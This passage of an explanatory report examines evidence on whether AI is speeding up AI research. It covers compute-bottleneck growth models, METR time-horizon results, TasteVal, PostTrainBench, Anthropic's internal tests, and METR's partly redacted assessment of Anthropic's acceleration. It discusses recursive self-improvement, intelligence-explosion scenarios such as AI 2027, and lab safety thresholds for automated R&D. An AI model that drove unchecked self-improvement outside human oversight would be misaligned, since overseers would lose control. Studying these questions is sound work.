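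Burtsev also warns against using a lab's speed of progress to judge whether its loop has a reproduction number above 1. A lab with enormous resources can advance quickly while the number is below 1, and a lab can pass 1 with no visible change for a while. A doubling of the pace at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a number above or below 1.

Lifland and colleagues added training time to the AI Futures Model in August, which lowered the model's probability of very fast takeoffs. Training time matters less for a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*, which takes months and in which OpenBrain keeps updating the same models.

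### When extra researchers run out of chips

Under Cotra's square-root rule, the pace of research grows with the square root of labour, so a lab with a fixed number of chips could reach any pace by adding enough labour. A hundred times the labour gives ten times the pace, and a million times gives a thousand times. Sceptics object that extra researchers would eventually just wait for chips.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection using a formula that economists apply to factories. If K is experiment compute and L is labour, both set to 1 today, then:

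pace = (½Kˢ + ½Lˢ)¹ᐟˢ

The number s describes how well labour and compute can replace each other. At s = 0, the formula becomes the square-root rule. When s is negative, labour and compute are complements, and adding labour alone can raise the pace of research only up to a ceiling. The simplest case is s = −1, which is equivalent to spending half the time behind each result on thinking and half on waiting for experiments. Unlimited labour can eliminate the thinking time but not the waiting, so by Amdahl's law the pace can never more than double.

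The table shows how many times faster algorithmic progress would go with more labour and the same chips:

| s | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

The value −0.4 comes from American manufacturing. An Epoch AI post quoted by Forethought used this value to argue that a software explosion would fizzle out after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

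The last three rows are close together at ten times the labour, which is roughly where Cotra puts Anthropic. Evidence from labs today therefore does little to show which of them is right, though they imply very different futures. The first row is harder to defend, because its ceiling of 2 can't be correct if AI labour really has made algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast.

Forethought thinks s is most likely between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. Factory studies typically compare cases where the ratio of labour to machinery differs by a factor of about two, so using them here means extrapolating to factors of thousands or millions. These studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. AI researchers can also do things that have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory, such as trying an idea on a much smaller model first or stopping a hopeless experiment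 early.

Another of its arguments is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that these don't need less compute because the largest models keep growing. But if those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, which left capacity for fewer experiments of that size. This is the most persuasive of the replies because it rests on historical evidence.

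Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog. Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that, despite this bottleneck, effective compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other at real AI labs. They collected wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. If labour and compute are good substitutes, a lab should shift heavily towards compute when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity of substitution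 measures the size of that shift, and a value above 1 means a fixed supply of compute puts no hard ceiling on research output.

Their basic model gave an estimate of 2.58, which implies that labour could easily replace compute. Their second model, which counts how many experiments a lab can run at close to the size of the largest models, gave −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

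The models give different results because compute got cheaper while experiments got more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth but the largest models need a hundred times as many calculations, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. In the first model, labs shifted their spending towards compute as it got cheaper, as buyers do when they have good substitutes. In the second, labs spent a growing share of their money on experiments even though the cost of an experiment rose faster than wages, which suggests labs couldn't do without them.

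The data can't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. The basic result is also uncertain, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

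If the true value is below 1, their theory rules out an explosion on fixed chips unless ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

### Growth through the wider economy

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that most of AI's value will come from broad automation, not from research and development. On this view, AI does ordinary work in offices, warehouses and hospitals, and that work pays for more chips and produces more data, which lead to better AI. Davidson and Houlden cite Erdil and Barnett as doubting that a software explosion could continue past a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

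Cunningham and colleagues include these loops in their fullest model, and their numbers allow a rough test. If money buys only training compute, the economic loop sustains itself when one more point on the capabilities index raises output by about 15%. At that rate, the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 would have had to make the economy almost twelve times larger, so broad automation is still far from driving explosive growth. A single lab's budget could grow at a rate much closer to that.

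If AI could automate many kinds of work, a lab that kept its AI for internal use would give up more revenue and data, but so far labs have funded most of their spending with outside investment.

The economic loop is also slow because it requires building data centres, so a research loop inside a lab could run first. Cunningham and colleagues show that such a loop needs only the narrow set of abilities useful for improving algorithms. The equations therefore allow fast progress inside labs alongside slow change outside, the combination Anthropic described.

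### Naam's case against an explosion

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) he argues that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He thinks real AI research is harder than the benchmarks suggest and that impressive AI scores bring sharply diminishing returns. Keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. As of September 2026, he saw no signs of acceleration.

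Naam's estimate is much more pessimistic than the 9% and 15% above, which imply that the loop needs to be less than twice as strong. We can reach a number in his range by assuming that Anthropic's real uplift was 2, instead of the 4 suggested by the staff survey, and that labour makes up half of research effort. Each point on the index would then have added only about 2% to research productivity, and the loop would have to be about seven times stronger. Neither assumption is unreasonable, so the data available in September were consistent with a loop close to the threshold and with one far below it.

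The claim that nothing was accelerating has held up worst, since METR published its estimate of a doubling less than six weeks later. Naam's argument about resources has held up better, and Cotra relies on the same mechanism. In her forecast, uplift rises to ten because AI has to make up for ideas getting harder to find. She and Naam disagree about whether AI's help is growing fast enough to outpace that difficulty.

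The AI also keeps changing, so a feedback loop that is weak today may not be weak next year. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They also describe how such gains can run out. If a piece of software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency. A lab might therefore progress quickly while its agents fix everything that is easy to measure, then slow down when only the hard parts remain.

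The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, also concedes a point to the sceptics. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he recalls having argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essay, doubts that the dispute deserves so much attention. In his introduction to the essay, he wrote that AI was improving so rapidly that it would look godlike by 2040 with or without an intelligence explosion, and in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) he questions whether an explosion is the right focus for discussions of AI safety. However, the speed of AI progress matters a great deal for who gets to use the best AI.

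### What speed does to a release lag

As an illustration, suppose a lab always releases its models four months after it starts using them. The table shows how much progress, measured at the old pace, the lab makes in those four months:

| Research speed-up | Old-pace progress during a four-month release lag |
|---|---|
| 1 (no speed-up) | 4 months |
| 2 | 8 months |
| 10 | 40 months |

The relevant number is the research speed-up, which is far smaller than the labour uplift. Cotra estimates that AI improves about twice as fast when researchers work ten times as fast, so the present gap would equal eight months of progress at the old pace, rather than the forty implied by the labour uplift.

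The compute bottleneck also limits how much progress a short delay can hide. If s is −0.4, algorithms can improve at most 5.7 times as fast on the same chips. If algorithms account for half of progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, AI as a whole can progress at most 3.3 times as fast, so a four-month lag hides no more than about thirteen months of progress at the earlier pace. A lab in that position would gain more by taking chips from customers to run experiments than by adding AI researchers.

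Withholding models could also slow the lab that does it. In Burtsev's model, labs learn from each other through published work, shared tools and people who change jobs. Suppose a gain at one of two similar labs leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same lab and 0.4 times as large at the other. Together the labs have a reproduction number of 1.1, so they can sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. If both stop sharing, each falls back to 0.7 and the acceleration dies out. A lab can cut itself off and keep accelerating only if its own reproduction number is already above 1, as OpenBrain's is in *AI 2027*.

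## Tests of how well AI does research

Growth models depend on how much AI can contribute to research, and the most direct way to find out is to give it research tasks. Several groups did this in 2026, usually comparing the AI with skilled people doing the same work. Some parts of research are much harder to test than others. For example, judging whether a research question was worth asking takes far longer than timing a program. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that the easiest tasks to score are the least like real work therefore applies more to some of these tests than to others.

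### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the time skilled humans need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and records how long they take. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

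A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily replace two hours of an experienced employee's time, because METR's professionals start each task without prior context, like a new hire. A bug that takes a contractor two hours might take the engineer who wrote the code twenty minutes.

By early 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, out of 228, but its *Progress Report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.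 The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, allowed for errors in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's contractors were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimated horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

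Doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal amounts of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AIs on METR's earlier tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. A model could therefore need much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

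METR also tried tasks that a computer can't score, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its own researchers grade the designs. The researchers didn't consider any of them useful. METR still rated recent models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Designing a useful test is much closer to choosing a research direction than speeding up a program is. These results are therefore some of the best evidence for a remaining human advantage, though they reflect one organisation's opinion of one kind of work.

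Results on ordinary office work are similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where Hong works. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's capabilities index.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's results with what OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would take only about 18 months to make up. Naam's stronger argument is that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing much more slowly than the extrapolations, so the gap is widening.

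### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

An agent that codes well can still waste a week of chip time on a bad idea. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure the choice of experiments separately from the coding. The model under test only describes an experiment in words. Another model, always Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The model under test then decides what to try next, and the cycle repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours of chip time or five days have passed.

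The eight tasks include choosing data for pre-training and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that no model can train on them. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading the relevant research first. The experts used the same coding model and chip, but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models to beat.

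The main result is a "compute multiplier". If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 20, its multiplier is 2. This is close to Lifland's definition of research taste. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, measured against the experts' results and ignoring the chip time used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models reach an expert's score much sooner, but their lead over that score isn't growing nearly as fast. A lab short of chips would benefit from the time saved, but to advance the frontier it also needs results that no expert has reached.

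TasteVal's tasks are unusually convenient because scoring typically takes less than ten minutes and a model can see its score on practice data after every submission. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and the model was at a disadvantage because the experts had been able to see their scores. But frontier research often has no clear score, so the version with hidden scoring probably resembles it more closely.

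The strongest experts began by repeating an experiment to measure how much its result varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. The models tended to skip this step. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, for example, rarely repeated an experiment. On one chip this wastes some time, but a lab that trusts a lucky result could waste a very expensive training run on it.

To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model search the literature and sort 540 submissions by originality, from tuning a known recipe to inventing a new component. It found no inventions in the submissions, or in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published parts and 8% modified a published part. The lack of inventions by the models therefore isn't evidence that people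 are more inventive.

The test leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate what would follow if real frontier research improved at TasteVal's pace. Putting that pace into the AI Futures Model raises from 51% to 88% the probability that better taste alone could keep progress accelerating. It also moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and eight tasks that each fit on one chip are limited evidence for it.

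### PostTrainBench

PostTrainBench tests a larger piece of a lab's work. An agent gets an open-weight model, one GPU and ten hours, and has to improve the model through post-training. The human comparison is with the versions that the models' own makers trained and released. Clark, in *Import AI 468*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, gives scores up to August 2026:

| System | Score |
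|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 9.9% |
| Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 23.2% |
| Opus 5 | 34.1% |
| Fable 5 | 41.8% |
| Opus 5 running in Locus, a research system from the start-up Intology | 44.7% |
| Human baseline | 51.1% |

Locus raised Opus 5's score by more than ten points without changing the model, so a poor result can reflect the agent's setup as well as the model's ability. Intology also built a version of the test without the ten-hour limit. Locus scored 51.6% on it, beating the human baseline, but used more than 4,000 hours of H100 time, about 400 times the normal allowance. An agent that needs that much computing power to match people is little help to a lab whose main shortage is chips. Clark guessed that a system would beat the human baseline within the normal limits before the end of 2026.

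### Three tests at Anthropic

In June 2026, Anthropic published three tests of its own models in the paper that described its three possible futures. The tests range from a task with a fixed goal to one where agents designed a whole research project.

In the most tightly defined test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster, but might get much further in a month. Comparing 52 with 4 therefore exaggerates the difference in ability, though the improvement between the two models is still very large.

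To test judgment, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

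Anthropic chose these moments because the person's decision had room for improvement, so 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. A club chess player would also look strong if tested only on positions where a grandmaster had blundered. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because Anthropic tested the models on the same moments.

In the most open-ended test, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. Anthropic scored the results by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

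Two people working normal hours for a week put in about 80 hours, so the agents worked roughly ten times as many hours, many of them in parallel. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method the agents found didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, possibly because it suited that particular experiment. A lab wants methods that work on its next big model, so this failure matters more than you would guess from the difference between 97% and 23%.

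A separate test, TASTE, measures how often models agree with researchers about which projects are worth doing. Anthropic had experienced AI safety researchers compare 92 pairs of proposals. Other researchers agree with the resulting choices an estimated 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. But the researchers agreed with other researchers only 53% of the time before they discussed their ratings and Anthropic dropped the less confident ones. Experts may be better than the models at choosing what to study, but they have trouble agreeing on which choices are good.

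### Creativity and mathematical proofs

CRUX, a study by a Princeton group, had agents do open-ended research and found limits in their creativity and judgment. This fits METR's results on test design and the lack of inventions in TasteVal. Narayanan, who is at Princeton, and Kapoor would also expect this, since they think agents will get much better at producing results before they get better at knowing which ones matter.

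The strongest evidence against a general limit on AI's creativity comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on it for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November, three computer scientists published a faster way to find the cheapest network connecting a set of points, and wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". So AI can have important new ideas, at least where they are easy to test. A proof checker can reject a thousand bad proofs with very little computing, whereas an AI lab may need weeks of chip time to learn that one training method is no better than the old one. Mathematicans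 had also already agreed that these problems were worth solving, so the results are only weak evidence about whether AI can choose its own.

### Trials with developers

Benchmarks measure AI working alone, but most AI research in 2026 still involves people working with AI. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers and found that AI slowed them down, by 19% according to the online summary *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. People still cite this result, but it describes models from early 2025. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, newer models sped developers up.

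METR couldn't say by how much, because AI had become too useful for the trial to work properly. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose AI would halve the time a developer spends on four of her ten tasks and make no difference to the other six. If she keeps those four out, the trial will show no benefit. Many developers had also started running several agents at once, which made it unclear how long each task had taken.

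METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem of missing tasks by giving everyone the same task and randomly assigning which AI model they use. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which Anthropic released about four months later. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

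This is a small version of the comparison between old and new AI models needed for the growth models. A speed-up of 1.8 in four months is large, but optimising a script is the kind of work that AI does best. The same researchers might gain much less in a week that included discussing what to try next.

### The remaining human bottleneck

Of the assumptions that separate the two forecasts, these tests bear most directly on whether the need for human judgment limits how much AI can speed up research. They are evidence against the idea that people must design each experiment, since Opus 5.5 did that more efficiently than experts when it had a clear problem and a score. The need for people to choose problems and decide which results to trust could plausibly still limit the speed-up. Models are improving at the parts of this work that have been tested, but from a lower level than in experiment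 design. This mix of abilities resembles that of Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, which is better at running experiments than at choosing what to study.

A proper test of research judgment, the remaining cap, would let models and people choose their own research problems, give them the same resources, and wait to see whose choices led to better results. That could take a year or more, by which time the models would be out of date. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. The disagreement about judgment may therefore last until labs find out whether they can do without people to choose the problems.

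None of these tests can show who will have access to the agents, because a model gets the same score whether its maker sells it or keeps it in-house. METR's November report covers public models, and outsiders could also use Opus 5.5 when it beat the experts on TasteVal, but that shows only that Anthropic was willing to sell that model. If the next model scored higher, Anthropic would have more reason to reserve it for its own research, because it would get more out of every chip, but customers would also pay more for it.

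## Records from inside the labs

A test with a fixed score can show that Opus 5.5 designs experiments well, but not how much that speeds up Anthropic's research. Measuring the speedup requires the lab's own records, such as the scores of its unreleased models and the computing power used to train them. Until late 2026, outsiders mostly had to rely on what the labs chose to tell them. METR then published its findings from eleven weeks of examining some of Anthropic's records.

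### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work done between 12 August and 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

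Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It had to rely on the scores Anthropic gave it, though it could ask the staff what the scores meant.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens (the units in which labs charge for AI use), most of which it used to analyse the data. According to the Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and has also received tokens from other labs. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

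METR's need for access is probably a bigger problem than the tokens. METR acknowledges that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticised them anyway, but a lab that dislikes an assessment can decline the next one. Midway through this assessment, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about that division.

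### Twice the old pace

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

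Brinsa explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on an assumption about how difficult the test questions are. If many questions are about equally hard, a model that improves slightly may suddenly solve most of them, and its score will jump unless the index allows for the bunching. METR tried other assumptions and got results from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

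Including models from all developers reduces the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. If the earlier figures were too low, the headline figure exaggerates the recent rise at Anthropic.

If Anthropic happened to progress slowly during the starting period, before October 2025, a return to normal would look like acceleration. Its newest models also get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, so those benchmarks no longer measure improvement very well.

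Even an exact figure would measure only work that someone can specify and grade. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that scores on such work reflect performance in real jobs. In METR's tests, models were much weaker at designing useful evaluations than at optimising code, and METR considers the link between its estimate and broader ability uncertain.

### What the unreleased models add

The public could already see that Anthropic's models had improved quickly. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see an unchanged pace apart from a single jump with Mythos Preview.

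A one-time jump and a doubled pace are hard to tell apart over one year. On METR's graph, the newer trend is about 29 index points a year, which implies about 15 a year before. If the pace stays at 15 but one unusually good model adds 14 points, the total for the year is still 29. But over the next six months, the lab gains about 7 points if there was only a jump, and about 14 if the pace has doubled.

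Some of those later points come from the unreleased models, which METR could date by when most Anthropic employees got access. The models' scores kept climbing. According to Mowshowitz, adding the recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in a document Anthropic published with an earlier model. The change is small, but it makes a single jump much less plausible.

Progress may have both jumped and sped up. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) had Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data quite well. If that is right, Anthropic did make about two years of progress in one year, but it shouldn't expect to do so again without a further speed-up.

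### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A lab can speed up for reasons other than automated research. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which people had created with a new training method.

Another possibility is that Anthropic just used more chips. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a Substack analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that the model might have had unusually large training compute for its date, in which case progress could slow again as compute returned to trend. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. The Substack analysis also reports that Anthropic credited Mythos Preview's gains to human research, not AI assistance.

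METR agrees that other factors probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but it guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It calls this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on the figure.

The interviews show why. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both could be right about their own teams, or they could be describing the same gain, since a new researcher with a good idea gets more from it when an agent can write the code within hours.

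METR reports that Anthropic's AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life". So the doubling, if it is real, happened while people still ran the research. In their joint essay with the *AI 2027* team, Narayanan and Kapoor had agreed that partial automation would speed up research, but not dramatically. A doubling is near the upper limit of what they agreed to.

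*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This would be some of the best available evidence against a low limit on the speed-up if Anthropic had not redacted the details.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say when a redaction affected its conclusions, and it published a table describing what it had seen but couldn't discuss. The removed material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

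Readers can check how the index scores fit METR's trend lines, as dprkay did, and see how much the result changes under other assumptions. The 80% figure is harder to check because, as Cotra points out, METR's reasons for attributing most of the current pace to AI are redacted. Outsiders cannot tell whether those reasons would persuade a sceptic, and METR itself warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

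Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. That may be true, since METR's team saw more than the index and mostly settled on about two. But the public has to trust METR's judgment more than METR says is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research and that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster.

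The House of Commons business committee tried to see the full version. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, wrote to the committee's chair on 4 December 2026, broadly agreeing with METR's conclusions but refusing to supply the unredacted report. The chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that the need to keep commercial secrets out of print did not justify withholding them from a committee that would read them in private. He has a point, although every extra reader adds some risk of a leak.

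The redactions are weak evidence of hoarding, because most companies protect trade secrets and Anthropic can sell a model while hiding how it made it. But if the hidden details would help rivals go faster, at least some of Anthropic's lead depends on knowledge that customers don't get when they buy access to Claude.

### The August risk report

METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August 2026 with its private version. The public version described a significant gain in research speed from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of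 1.97.

The public sentence was technically compatible with all of this, but a reader could easily read "not yet by a factor of 2" as 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

A doubling in speed matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration plausibly comes from AI automating that research. In the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has.

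That depends partly on the baseline. METR compares the present with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, but the policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much. If an earlier stretch was faster than METR's baseline, a doubling on METR's measure wouldn't be enough under the policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious than Cotra and concerns earlier models. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

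Anthropic has commercial reasons both to overstate and to understate how fast its research is speeding up. It was preparing for what could be the largest share offering in history, and investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating. But the same news makes regulation more likely, particularly after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for labs to slow down. The August report erred on the side of understating the acceleration. These mixed incentives are a reason to want an outside check on a lab's numbers, whether they lean high or low.

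### What the labs say about themselves

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May, up from low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. At Google, AI generates about half of new code.

The share of code written by Claude is a poor measure of how fast a team works, because a team could have Claude write all its code and then spend all the time saved checking it. Anthropic therefore also reports the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

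One of Anthropic's examples shows another way to overstate it. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic would hardly have paid an engineer to spend four years on them, so they weren't worth that much of an engineer's time.

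Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every model he tried gave more than a twofold uplift from coding agents alone. The square-root rule from the growth models shows roughly how this works. If code and all other research labour matter equally, and only code increases eightfold, output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If half of the new code is padding, the real increase in code is fourfold and the uplift drops to 2.

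Anthropic measured Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but a Claude model decided which sessions had succeeded. Anthropic also found that automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This figure is more convincing because the incidents were real and Anthropic's engineers had missed the bugs.

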